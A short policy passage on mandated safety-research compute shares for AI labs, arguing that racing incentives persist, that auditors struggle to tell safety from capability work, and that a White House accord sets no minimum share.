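Even if labs honor a required share of computing for safety research, it may not be enough if they keep racing. It wouldn't remove the advantage of finishing first, which is one reason labs hurry in Gan's racing model. Enforcing any share would also require inspectors who can tell what a lab's chips are doing. Cloud companies can see whether a customer is training a model or serving users, but distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder. The White House accord requires auditors but sets no minimum share of safety computing for them to check.
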